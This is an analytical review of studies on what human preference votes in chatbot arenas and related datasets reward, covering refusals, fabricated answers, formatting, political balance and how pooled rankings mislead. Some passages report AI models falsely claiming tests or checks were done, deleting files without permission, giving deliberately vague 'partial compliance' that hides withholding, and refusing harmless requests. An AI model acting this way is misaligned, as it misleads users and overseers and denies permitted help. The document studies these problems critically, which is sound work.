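Votes may also reward models for bluffing. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* reports an experiment on how people react to this. Each of its 599 participants in the United States saw 18 general questions, such as whether you should wash chicken before cooking it. The researchers had prepared a correct answer, a plausible false answer and a refusal for each question, and showed each participant only one of the three. Each participant saw either no refusals, two or four. The table gives their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants did not rate refusals for accuracy.

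| What the participant saw | Satisfaction | Perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Fabricated answer | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Refusal with a reason, 2 of 18 questions | 1.9 | |
| Refusal with a reason, 4 of 18 questions | 1.4 | |
| Refusal without a reason | 1.2 | |

The reasons were brief, for example that the AI had found conflicting information. They helped when refusals were rare, but the gain was too small to distinguish from chance when refusals were more frequent. Even the best-received refusals scored more than a point below a fabrication. The fabrication would presumably win most votes if an arena paired the two, but this experiment collected separate ratings rather than choices between answers.

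Participants rated the fabricated answers clearly less accurate than the correct ones, so mistaking a false answer for a good one can't fully explain its higher score. The paper suggests that people value a definite answer in itself. But an accuracy rating of 3.1 is close to the middle of the scale, which suggests that many participants thought the answer might well be true. Someone who wants to know whether swallowed gum is harmful could reasonably prefer an answer that might be right to no answer at all. The participants rated each answer without seeing the correct one. If they had seen it and still preferred the fabrication to the refusal, that would be much stronger evidence that they value a definite answer over an honest one.

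Participants also tended to be more satisfied when the AI seemed more confident, with an average correlation of 0.51 across the fabricated answers. The experiment did not vary confidence separately, so it is unclear whether perceived confidence raised satisfaction or the reverse.

When asked at the end whether they would rather get some answer from an AI system than none, participants averaged 3.0, exactly neutral. Yet their ratings of individual answers showed a gap of 1.8 points between a fabrication and an unexplained refusal. The question didn't mention that the answer might be false, and support for "some answer" would probably have been lower if it had. These results would fit people wanting an answer in the moment but being less sure, on reflection, that an AI should always give one.

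Refusals also hurt people's opinion of the whole system less than their opinion of single answers. At the end of the session, participants rated the AI on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, and said whether they intended to use it in future. The overall scores did not differ detectably between systems that never refused, refused rarely or refused more often, though the 95% margin of error leaves room for a modest penalty of up to about 0.3 points. Arenas collect most of their votes one answer at a time, so they may exaggerate how much an occasional admission of ignorance puts people off a model. These refusals were all about missing or conflicting information. Refusals on ethical grounds, which arena voters also penalise, might affect people's opinion of a system differently.

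People who strongly dislike uncertainty were an exception. They rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the systems that did. They were also worse at telling fabricated answers from correct ones. They rated correct answers 0.72 points more accurate than fabricated ones, compared with 0.93 points among people comfortable with uncertainty. The users who most favour a model that always answers are therefore also among the most likely to believe its wrong answers.

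### What clinicians vote for

If people vote for bad answers mainly because they don't recognise them as bad, experts should vote for them less often. *Preferred, Not Safer* examines this with 26,804 votes by more than 730 clinicians, who compared answers to medical questions without knowing which of 13 models had written them. The clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. A score of −1 or −2 counts as a failure, meaning the answer could mislead or endanger someone.

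Bradley-Terry ratings based on the votes turned out to be a poor guide to safety. The top-rated model, gpt-oss-120b, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of its scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash, in second place, failed in 7.2%, and Llama 3.3 70B, which came second to last, failed in only 6.8%. Across the 12 models for which the paper lists both figures, the correlation between rating and failure rate is about −0.06, so the rating says almost nothing about how often a model's answers are harmful. (One of the paper's charts prints a correlation of −0.61, which the listed figures don't reproduce.)

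However, the models did not all get the same questions. Each specialty chose which models to test, and some models were given images to interpret, such as heart traces, where 90% of answers failed on harmlessness or accuracy. A model could therefore have a high failure rate because its cases were harder. Neither gpt-oss-120b nor Gemini 2.5 Flash was given heart traces, so comparing them is more informative, but their other questions may still have differed.

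The individual votes avoid this problem because both answers in a pair respond to the same question. In 5,168 comparisons, the same clinician voted and scored both answers. The paper reports how often the preferred answer scored worse and how often it scored no better. The difference between these two figures is how often the scores tied.

| Criterion | Preferred answer scored higher | Scores equal | Preferred answer scored lower |
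|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54% | 42% | 4% |
| Accuracy | 61% | 37% | 2% |

*Preferred, Not Safer* stresses that in 46% of votes the preferred answer wasn't rated safer, but in nearly all of those the two answers were rated equally safe. When clinicians saw a difference in safety, they preferred the safer answer 93% of the time. When they saw a difference in accuracy, they preferred the more accurate answer 97% of the time. These results are much more favourable to voting than the paper's title suggests. They also fit the idea that people who vote for a defective answer often haven't noticed the defect.

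The true figures are probably somewhat lower. A clinician who has just chosen an answer may score it generously to be consistent, and the clinicians agreed less about accuracy than about most other criteria. A voter's scores also wouldn't reflect any errors the voter missed. A better test would have one group of clinicians vote and another score the same answers.

Answers often tied on safety, so other traits could decide many of the votes. A regression using only length, clarity and completeness explained slightly more of the variation in votes than one using only harmlessness and accuracy (0.588 against 0.551, on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing). Using all the features together gave 0.731, far less than the sum of the two, so the groups must overlap a great deal. The paper calls length, clarity and completeness surface features. That seems fair for length but not for completeness,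 since an answer that leaves out a warning sign is both incomplete and dangerous. Refusals and advice to seek urgent care explained almost none of the variation, but both were rare in these answers, so the result doesn't show that clinicians are indifferent to caution.

Length is still some cause for concern. The models that clinicians preferred tended to be more accurate when answers were short (a correlation of 0.62), but not when they were long (0.01). Long answers also failed on harmlessness more often, at 50% compared with 23%. (Both rates are higher than any single model's, so the paper must have counted failures differently here.) Errors may be easier to miss in long answers, or long answers may have gone with long and difficult case descriptions, which also had more failures.

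The paper also recalculates the ranking after reversing every vote in which a clinician preferred the answer they themselves scored lower on harmlessness or accuracy. Several of the more cautious models moved up. The reversal approximates asking clinicians to reconsider their votes with the safety scores in front of them, but the researchers made the changes for them. Some clinicians might have stood by their vote, for example because the safer answer was too vague to use.

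### Conduct that the voter never sees

Even experts can't vote against something they didn't see. This problem is growing as people use models as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Arena reports that users gave the agents on its site 160,480 tasks in one week. The agent used at least one tool in about three quarters of sessions and ran commands on a computer in 41%. A user who asks an agent to fix a program may look at the result and a short summary, but hardly anyone reads every command.

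Suppose two agents fix the same program equally well, but neither tests the fix. One admits this, while the other claims that all the tests passed. A user who judges by the summaries will probably prefer the false report because it is more reassuring. Their vote would then reward deception, even though they value honesty and think they are choosing the more careful agent.

On 8 October 2026, Arena launched the Arena Alignment Index, a ranking that targets this kind of conduct. It compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions with real users. GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers, and newer generations of models did better than older ones. But Arena found that leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks they had not made. In July, Arena had introduced a leaderboard that combines people's preferences with the factual accuracy of the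 answers, which addresses a similar weakness in ordinary votes.

Users' views are harder to guess in milder cases. If an agent fixes a second bug without asking, for example, some users would welcome it and others would resent it. Arena could find out by showing users what the agent did in their session and asking again whether they were satisfied. Users who changed their minds would have first judged without knowing something that mattered to them, while an unchanged answer would show much more clearly than the first what the user wants from an agent.

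## Which values show up in votes?

A vote can show a user's preference about a trait only if the two answers differ in that trait. Suppose a user asks whether the government should raise the minimum wage, and both models give the arguments without taking a side. The user may have a strong preference about whether chatbots should take sides, but the vote will depend on something else, so even a million such votes would provide no evidence about that preference.

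*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes measurable preferences from expressed preferences. A measurable preference is a trait on which the paired answers in a dataset differ, so votes could in principle show what people think of it. Researchers can check which traits are measurable before anyone votes, because this depends only on the answers. An expressed preference is a measurable trait that predicts which answer wins. If a measurable trait doesn't predict the winner, voters are indifferent to it on average, perhaps because opposite tastes cancel out. Votes can't show what people think of a trait that isn't measurable.

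### Finding the traits

Most earlier studies began with a list of traits to test, such as length or flattery. Movva and colleagues used a program to search seven datasets of people's choices for traits that nobody had thought to list.

They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. Whatever the two answers share, such as their topic, largely cancels out. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each difference using a few features from a fixed set of 32, about four for a typical pair.

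At this stage a feature is only a number, so GPT-5 named it by reading five pairs in which the feature was especially strong and describing how the answers differed. Another model applied that description to 300 more pairs, and the researchers dropped any feature whose description did not match its numbers.

Finally, they ran a regression for each named feature. It resembles the one used for style control, but it includes only the differences in that feature and in length, and leaves out the model scores. They report how much having the feature changes an answer's predicted win rate against an equally long answer without it.

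They first removed questions with objectively right answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, because correctness may decide those votes and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. This removes some of the effect of capability from the results, but it also limits which values the method can find. For example, the method can detect that an answer is critical but not whether the criticism is true, so it can't measure a preference for honesty.

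The table gives some results for three datasets. PRISM and Community Alignment are research datasets in which participants chose among several answers to their own prompts.

| Dataset | Trait of the answer | Change in win rate (points) | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold | +19 | 45% |
| Arena | Claims it can generate images | −3 | 9% |
| Arena | Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 | 9% |
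| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| PRISM | Gives substantive information about abortion | +11 | 4% |
| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 | 10% |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't give personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Suggests actions, not changes of mindset | +17 | 15% |
| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 | 10% |
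| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the user's circumstances | +1 | 12% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |

Refusing had the largest effect of any trait in the Arena data. If the effect is symmetrical, −31 points means that the refusing answer won about 34.5% of the time and its opponent about 65.5%. That is a mild penalty for an outright refusal, for two reasons. The regression holds length constant, which removes some of the penalty for short refusals, as style control does. The feature also seems to cover more than outright refusals, since it occurs in 16% of pairs, while an AI judge found an explicit refusal in only 8.8%. But each regression controls only for length, so the figure also includes any penalty for the plain layout of refusals.

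Voters tended to favour the more sexually explicit answer even when neither model refused the request. This preference persisted when Movva and colleagues controlled for refusals, and again when they removed every pair in which either model explicitly refused. Claiming to be able to generate images had little effect on votes. The claim was presumably false for most of these models, so this is weak evidence that voters don't reliably punish a model for overstating its abilities.

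These figures are all correlations, but some evidence suggests that the features are often people's real reasons. Some Community Alignment participants had explained their choices in writing, and 60% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one feature that applied to the pair, compared with 33% when the researchers substituted random features that didn't apply. Across the datasets, using the features to predict people's choices also gives about two thirds of the improvement over guessing that a reward model gives.

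### One instruction, two sets of traits

The source of a dataset's answers heavily affects what the dataset can measure. PRISM and Community Alignment both told participants to start conversations guided by their values. But PRISM took its answers from 21 models, while Community Alignment had a single model write four answers to each prompt and told it to make their values diverse.

The PRISM answers differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. When a participant raised abortion or religion, one model might give concrete information and another might decline to answer. The Community Alignment answers were alike in style but differed in their recommendations and the values they expressed. Some discussed social justice or the environment, and some were more hopeful than others. PRISM can therefore show how people react when a model avoids a subject, but it is weaker evidence about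 which values people want a model to express when it does engage. Community Alignment has roughly the opposite strengths.

Like PRISM, arenas compare answers from different developers' models, so they can measure a preference about a value only if those models happen to differ on it.

Even a large effect on a measurable trait can give a misleading picture of users' values. Answers that emphasised sustainability did very badly in Community Alignment, at −34 points. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. The participants' politics also make it less likely that they cared little about the environment, since 75% placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Someone who asks for birthday dinner ideas may reject a lecture on food miles without having anything against the environment. A model trained on these choices could still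 learn to avoid the subject when users do ask about it.

The setting can also reverse a preference. In a comparison across datasets, an informal tone with jokes and emoji helped answers win in Arena but hurt them more than any other trait in PRISM. People who come to discuss religion presumably want a different tone from people trying out a chatbot for fun.

### Strong reactions to rare traits

Another way to look for values is to test a fixed list of traits. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, did this with 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, which date from June to August 2024. For each pair of answers, a Gemini model judged which one showed a trait more, if they differed at all. The researchers then calculated the trait's strength:

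strength = (2 × agreement − 1) × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the judge saw a difference in the trait. Agreement is the share of those pairs in which the voter chose the answer with more of the trait. The part in brackets is a version of Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of how much two sets of judgments agree beyond chance. Strength runs from −1 to 1 and is zero if the trait never differs or is unrelated to the vote.

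| Most rewarded | Strength | Least rewarded | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 0.17 | More concise | −0.09 |
| More verbose | 0.16 | More avoidant tone | −0.07 |
| More factually correct | 0.11 | Acknowledges limits or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
| More examples | 0.10 | Refuses to answer | −0.05 |
| More confident | 0.10 | Ends with a follow-up question | −0.03 |

Refusing has the largest effect in the other study but a very small one here because here the effect is multiplied by relevance. To use invented numbers, suppose one answer refuses in 8% of pairs, and voters choose it in only 19% of those. The strength is −0.62 × 0.08, or about −0.05. Now suppose the answers differ in how much uncertainty they admit in half of all pairs, and voters choose the more uncertain one 45% of the time. The strength is −0.10 × 0.5, which is also −0.05. An intense reaction to a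 rare trait can therefore get the same score as a slight reaction to a common one. This makes strength a good guide to what decides most votes, but a poor guide to how much people care about a trait when it comes up.

The toolkit also tests whether an answer raises ethical considerations. That trait is in neither half of the table, so its strength in the Arena data must lie between −0.03 and 0.10. When Findeis and colleagues compared successive Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini models on 500 Arena prompts, the three families were much alike on this trait. This suggests that the trait seldom differs enough to be measurable, although they had filtered out offensive prompts, which probably removed many of the occasions for an ethical remark. A strength in that range therefore doesn't show that voters are indifferent to whether a chatbot brings up ethics.

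The topics people bring to arenas make such differences rarer still. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) studied 18,319 votes from Chatbot Arena in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*. About 27% of the prompts concerned engineering and technology and another 10% computer science, compared with 5% for the social sciences. The researchers had GPT-4o suggest why each voter might have preferred the winner, and its reasons included clarity for 48% of the votes, thoroughness for 39% and accuracy for 29%. Since GPT-4o guessed the reasons from the answers, it may have missed any that voters would have been embarrassed to give.

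Rare traits can still change a ranking, because some models show them far more often than others. Movva and colleagues recalculated Arena's ratings after reversing votes that had gone against refusals, because they judged that many of these votes rewarded unsafe answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points. A 112-point gain raises a model's expected win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to 66%. Reversing a vote is more drastic than deleting it, because it turns a loss into a win instead of only removing the loss. Even so, the models' positions clearly depended a good deal on how often they refused.

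### How refusals fare

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, examined refusals in 49,938 Chatbot Arena comparisons, each with a single prompt and one answer from each model. He labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier, which was right 88% of the time on answers it hadn't seen. It separates ethical refusals, such as declining to explain how to hack a computer, from technical ones, such as being unable to give today's gold price for lack of access to it. It also identifies disclaimers, in which the model states a concern or limitation but still attempts the task.

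| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Ordinary answers won 36% of the time and ethical refusals 8%, or 4% when the opponent gave an ordinary answer. A regression that controls for the two models, the length of both answers and how the opponent responded gives similar results. In that regression, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21.

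Pasch tested whether voters are more forgiving of a refusal when the request was clearly harmful. He ran the prompts behind the ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags material such as hate speech or instructions for crime. Refusals won 11% of the time on flagged prompts and 7% on the rest. He concludes that people accept a refusal more readily when it has an obvious justification.

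That may be right, but these figures don't separate refusals compared with a real answer from refusals compared with another refusal. Both models are presumably more likely to refuse a flagged prompt, and one refusal can easily beat another. Ties were more common on flagged prompts (45% of results) than on the others (38%), which fits this explanation. The breakdown by type of harm is even less reliable, because Pasch lists identical percentages for sexual and violent prompts, and again for the two categories of illicit prompts, which looks like a copying error.

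Seventy percent of the ethical refusals were responses to prompts that the tool did not flag. These prompts included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Much of the penalty may therefore be for excessive caution, which even people who want strict safeguards could dislike.

The wording of a refusal makes some difference to how often it wins. Among ethical refusals, an extra standard deviation of length, which probably means added reasons or alternatives, went with a 9-point higher win rate. Closer similarity to the prompt's wording went with a 1.6-point gain. Length had no detectable effect for technical refusals, perhaps because a model has little to add after saying that it can't, for example, look up the gold price.

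Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested wording in an experiment with 480 people in the United States. Each participant read eight requests, together with a motive to imagine having. One request was for classic jokes, and the motive was either to compile a coffee-table book or to find material for offending people. The participant then saw one of five kinds of response, all written in advance by GPT-4o:

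- a bare refusal
- a refusal with an explanation
- a refusal that offered something related
- partial compliance
- full compliance

Full compliance got the best ratings whether the user's motive was innocent or malicious, and motive made little difference to the ratings overall. Partial compliance came second. It scored lower than full compliance on helpfulness, satisfaction, transparency and willingness to use the chatbot again, but the drop was less than half as large as for a bare refusal.

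The result for transparency is odd because the researchers define partial compliance as a deliberately vague or incomplete response that appears cooperative and never mentions that the model is holding back. A bare refusal at least makes it clear that the model is declining. Participants may have preferred partial compliance because general information is better than nothing, or because they didn't realise the model had refused them. If they didn't realise, they preferred the least honest kind of refusal. Telling some participants that the model had left out details on purpose would help to distinguish between these explanations.

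Arena votes are unlikely to settle the question, because partial compliance is barely measurable in them. Zheng and colleagues found that nine models used partial compliance less often than other kinds of refusal. Reward models also tended to give it low scores, so training may discourage it.

### A value or an unmet request?

Votes against refusals may not show that people think chatbots should refuse less. Arena users vote on prompts they wrote themselves, and presumably most of them wanted an answer. Someone who votes against a refusal may think the model's rule is wrong, or may support the rule and only be annoyed at not getting an answer.

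A response with an ethical disclaimer expresses disapproval but still gives an answer. In Pasch's regression, ethical disclaimers lowered the win rate by 7 points, compared with 37 for ethical refusals. Technical disclaimers lowered it by 10 points, so voters apparently don't mind a moral caution much more than any other caution, provided they get an answer. This suggests that the missing answer accounts for most of the penalty on refusals.

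But it can't easily explain why ethical refusals did so much worse than technical ones, since neither gives the user an answer. Pasch suggests that an ethical refusal feels like a judgment of the user, while a technical one only reports a limitation. A more mundane explanation is that the opposing model gave a more useful answer in the ethical cases. When one model can't look up today's gold price, the other probably can't either, and can offer at most an old or invented figure. But a rude limerick that one model refuses to write may be easy for the other to write well. The regression controls for whether the opponent refused, but not for how useful its answer was.

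Movva and colleagues also analysed HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant, and found the opposite preference from Arena's. Answering a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered the win rate by 14 points. The people who made these choices were helping to train an assistant, while Arena users were mostly asking for themselves. The models and prompts also differed, so the difference in roles may not explain the whole reversal. It would be risky to treat either result as the public's settled view of refusals.

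The experiment by Zheng and colleagues partly removes the problem, because the participants hadn't written the requests. They still preferred full compliance, even when the imagined motive was malicious. But the researchers asked them to take the requester's point of view, and several questions were about being helped or frustrated, so the answers may describe how the requester would feel rather than what the participants themselves valued. The researchers also couldn't check whether participants stayed in the role.

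A better test would show the same pairs of answers to people who had no stake in the request. One group would choose the answer they would want if they had asked, and another would choose the answer a chatbot should give to everyone who types that prompt. If refusals lost equally badly in both groups, it would be much more likely that the votes reflect a value. If refusals did well in the second group, the original voters were probably reacting to their own unmet requests. Ideally, the second group would state a rule before seeing any answers, since Zheng and colleagues found that people's views of what was ethically appropriate depended strongly on the response they had just seen.

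### Taking sides in politics

Political questions avoid some of these difficulties, because a model can engage fully with the question whether or not it takes a side. In the PRISM results, definitive opinions lowered the win rate by 8 points, but declining to give personal opinions lowered it by 14. Movva and colleagues take this to mean that people want the model to engage, with the right amount of balance. A neutral tone and neutral discussions of religion each added 9 points, which supports this reading. But answers that withhold an opinion may also leave out most of the information, and if so, part of the 14-point drop is the ordinary penalty for refusing.

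PRISM can't show whether people want a chatbot to agree with them. Participants wrote their own prompts, so few people judged the same answers, and the data don't include their positions on the issues. Someone who rejected an answer that gave a definitive opinion on abortion may have disliked opinionated chatbots or held the opposite opinion.

Today's arenas may also be unable to measure some of these preferences. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) tested several models from earlier this year on political prompts. GPT-5.5 refused 1% of them and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 3%, so at most 4% of comparisons between the two would pair a refusal with an answer. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, which refused 8% and 10%, the limit is 18%. It should be easier to detect whether users prefer models that volunteer the other side's arguments. When a user asked for only one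 side, the five commercial models added caveats or counterarguments between 27% and 42% of the time, so often only one of the two answers in a comparison could include them.

Differences between left and right are harder to find, because most models lean the same way. In 2025, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed Americans pairs of anonymous answers to political questions. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations of 24 models on 30 topics. They judged which way the answers leaned, not which one they preferred. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. An arena that paired these models would seldom have let voters choose between left-leaning and right-leaning answers.

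The study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall collected some evidence about what people like by telling models to take a neutral stance and comparing the results with the models' usual answers. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that people found the neutral answers less biased and higher in quality, trusted them more, and were more willing to consider using the model. In a later round, described in Hall's *AI's Political Architecture*, Democrats, Republicans and Independents all gave much higher quality ratings to answers that evaluators had judged unslanted. Democrats and Republicans each rated answers slanted their own way higher than the other groups did, but still lower than the unslanted ones. Hall concludes that Americans on the whole don't want a chatbot that echoes their politics.

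This conclusion depends on people recognising slant in their own favour. If Republicans see an answer they agree with as common sense, they will count it as unslanted and also rate it highly, so the preference for unslanted answers would partly be a preference for agreement. The experiment with the neutral instruction is less affected by this problem because the researchers, not the participants, decided which answers were meant to be neutral. But it compared those answers only with the models' usual ones, not with answers that argued the participant's own side.

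*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares how people on opposing sides of an issue rated different chatbot answers. The 200 questions, some neutral and some highly charged, came from Reddit posts and covered 20 divisive American issues. The researchers collected the usual answers of five models. They also had GPT 5.4 write an answer arguing for each side and a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each. The 7,434 participants stated their own positions on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it or how. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1, and the last column gives the two sides equal weight.

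| Answer from GPT 5.4 | Conservative side of the issue | Liberal side of the issue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.685 |
| No instruction about sides | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

People on both sides gave their highest approval to the answer that argued their own case, but it beat the balanced answer by only 0.06. The gap was much wider on some issues. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% when an answer on abortion included the other side, and liberals' approval fell by 14% when an answer on moving police funding to social services did so. One opponent of school vouchers objected to a balanced answer by saying, "There are not two sides of this coin".

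The same participants considered an answer that argued only their side to be at least as fair as a balanced one. This supports the suspicion that people overlook slant in their own favour. It could also explain why Hall found a preference for unslanted answers while Stray and colleagues found a slight preference for agreement. The questions may also have contributed to this difference, since Hall's were neutral while many of the Reddit posts already took a side.

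Pooled votes can also hide what most people prefer. With equal numbers on each side, the balanced answer has the highest average approval even though neither side likes it best, because people dislike the opposing side's answer much more than they prefer their own side's answer to a balanced one. If votes followed these approval scores, a neutral model could top a leaderboard in a country where most people would rather have a chatbot that agreed with them. On these figures, a one-sided answer would have higher average approval than the balanced one only if more than about 78% of voters were on its side.

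## Whose votes are counted, and can developers shape the result?

A model's popularity can depend on how many voters hold each view, so it matters who votes. Arena publishes little about them. Its FAQ describes a global community of AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but gives no figures for age, education or country. Anyone can take part, so the voters are people who heard about the site and chose to spend time comparing chatbots. Vodrahalli and colleagues found a large share of engineering and computing prompts, which suggests that many voters are technical.

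More is known about the voters on SEAL Showdown, the rival arena, because Scale AI admits only verified users and allows each one account. About 32% are in Asia, 25% in North America, 20% in Europe, 12% in South America and 9% in Africa. Their prompts are mostly everyday questions, chat and writing tasks, with coding at 12%. Users with fewer than 20 battles account for 95% of all battles, so a small group of heavy users doesn't dominate the voting. But 89% of users have a college degree, the median age is 31 and only 7% are 55 or older. Scale can use these details to rate models separately for different groups, or to give underrepresented people more weight. Neither method helps much when a group is nearly absent, and only 5% of users have a high school education or less.

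Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, analysed about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. The data did not identify the voters, so they grouped the votes by language and language family and ranked the models separately in each group. In the language families, the top five models overall were on average 5 to 14 places away from their overall rank. Grok-4 came last in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hebrew, but that may only be because it writes poor Arabic. Some groups also had as few as 50 votes, too few to rank 52 models. The differences are therefore weak evidence that speakers of different languages want different values from a chatbot.

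Moondra and colleagues also report that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, because someone else made the opposite choice between the same two models. Any close contest produces this much cancellation, so the figure alone doesn't show deep disagreement. If every voter has the same 64% chance of choosing A, the 36 votes for B in every hundred cancel 36 of the votes for A, so 72% cancel even though the voters don't differ.

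### One voter's ranking

*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) looked for differences between people more directly by ranking models separately for each user. It used Arena votes from 2023 on 20 models and kept the 115 users, out of 13,383, who had voted at least 25 times. These users averaged 59 different prompts each.

They ranked the models for each person in two ways. Under Elo, the rating system used in chess, all models start with the same rating and the winner of each battle takes points from the loser, with more points for an upset. The Bradley-Terry model fits all of the person's votes at once. They then calculated the correlation between each person's ranking and the overall one, leaving out models that the person had never voted on. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship.

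| Method | Average correlation | Range | Users whose correlation differed detectably from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 0.43 | −0.32 to 0.90 | 43% |
| Bradley-Terry | 0.04 | −0.55 to 0.75 | 10% |

Gârbacea and colleagues go too far in concluding that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most users and, on the Bradley-Terry figures, actively misleading. With 59 votes, each of 20 models gets only about six battles. Suppose all users had identical tastes and the models' true ratings had a standard deviation of 100 points. By a rough calculation, one user's 59 votes would still produce a ranking that correlated only about 0.55 with the overall one, and 25 votes would manage about 0.4. The Elo average of 0.43 is close to what voters with identical tastes might produce.

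The Bradley-Terry average is much lower, likely because the method works badly with so few votes. For example, if a user has seen a model win twice and never lose, the model's best-fitting Bradley-Terry rating is infinite. Differences in taste can't easily explain the lower average, because the same people's votes gave 0.43 under Elo.

There is some evidence that users' preferences really differ. Gârbacea and colleagues could predict a user's Elo ratings from the topics and writing style of their prompts with 35% less error than by assuming that everyone was average. But they tested this on only 18 users, and chose the design of their prediction model by its performance on those same users. A stronger test would split each person's votes in half and check whether a ranking from one half predicts the other half better than the overall ranking does. Most voters would first have to vote far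 more often, since about 60% of SEAL Showdown's users have taken part in three battles or fewer.

### How one rating can mislead

If people do differ, pooling their votes can reverse what most of them lean towards. Suppose model A makes crude jokes and model B doesn't. Of 100 voters, 70 mildly enjoy the jokes and choose A 60% of the time. The other 30 can't stand them and choose A only 5% of the time. A's win rate is

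0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 5% = 43.5%

so A ends up about 45 rating points below B, even though 70% of voters lean towards it. The table shows what happens if the 30 objectors are less consistent.

| How often the 30 choose A | A's win rate | A's rating relative to B's |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43.5% | −45 |
| 20% | 48% | −14 |
| 40% | 54% | +28 |

In every row, 70 people lean towards A and 30 towards B. The rating changes because it depends on both how many people hold a view and how consistently they vote on it. Who visits the site also affects the rating. If the site attracted 85 people who enjoy the jokes and 15 who can't stand them, A would win about 52% of votes, although nobody's taste had changed.

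Consistent votes against jokes don't show that the objectors mind them more than the others enjoy them, so consistency alone doesn't make it fair for the objectors to count for more. Someone who always picks the answer in metric units may hardly care about units, while someone with passionate views on free speech may vote erratically because one answer has the better argument and the other the better conclusion.

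In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) show that a single rating can hide large differences in users' preferences. In their example, 60% of users rank six models from *a* down to *f*, and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. They then construct a second group of users who produce the same win rate for every pair of models, so the Bradley-Terry ranking is the same and *f* is last in both. Yet *f* is the favourite of 40% of the first group, while everyone in the second group ranks it fourth. The leaderboard therefore can't show whether the model at the bottom has values that a large minority loves or is nobody's favourite.

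Haghtalab and colleagues propose that, for a list of any length *k*, no model outside the top *k* should be preferred to all of the top *k* by much more than 1/*k* of users. With *k* = 2, the 40% who love *f* fall below the limit of one half. With *k* = 3, they exceed the limit of one third, so *f* deserves a place in the top three. They give a method for building such lists and report that, in experiments derived from Arena data, it did better by this standard than the usual ranking. The method requires each user to compare several pairs of models, because single votes from different people can't show which preferences the same person holds. It also ensures a place for large factions regardless of whether what they like is good for them.

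### Votes between near-copies

Bradley-Terry ratings also depend on the assumption, proposed by the psychologist Duncan Luce in 1959, that adding a third option leaves the odds between the first two unchanged. The standard objection concerns a commuter who is equally likely to drive or take a red bus. If the city adds an identical blue bus, Luce's rule keeps the car and the red bus at even odds, so each option gets a third of the trips. But the commuter would probably still drive half the time and split the other trips between the two buses. Similarly, a second neutral chatbot might take most of its votes from the first neutral one and few from a chatbot that takes sides.

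Arena's battles have only two options, so its votes can't test this rule directly, but they can test a related rule that odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 2 to 1, A should beat C by 4 to 1. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (*Similar Models, Broken Odds*, 2026) checked this with 1.8 million votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. They sorted pairs of models by how closely they were related and estimated how much more lopsided the votes were than the ratings implied.

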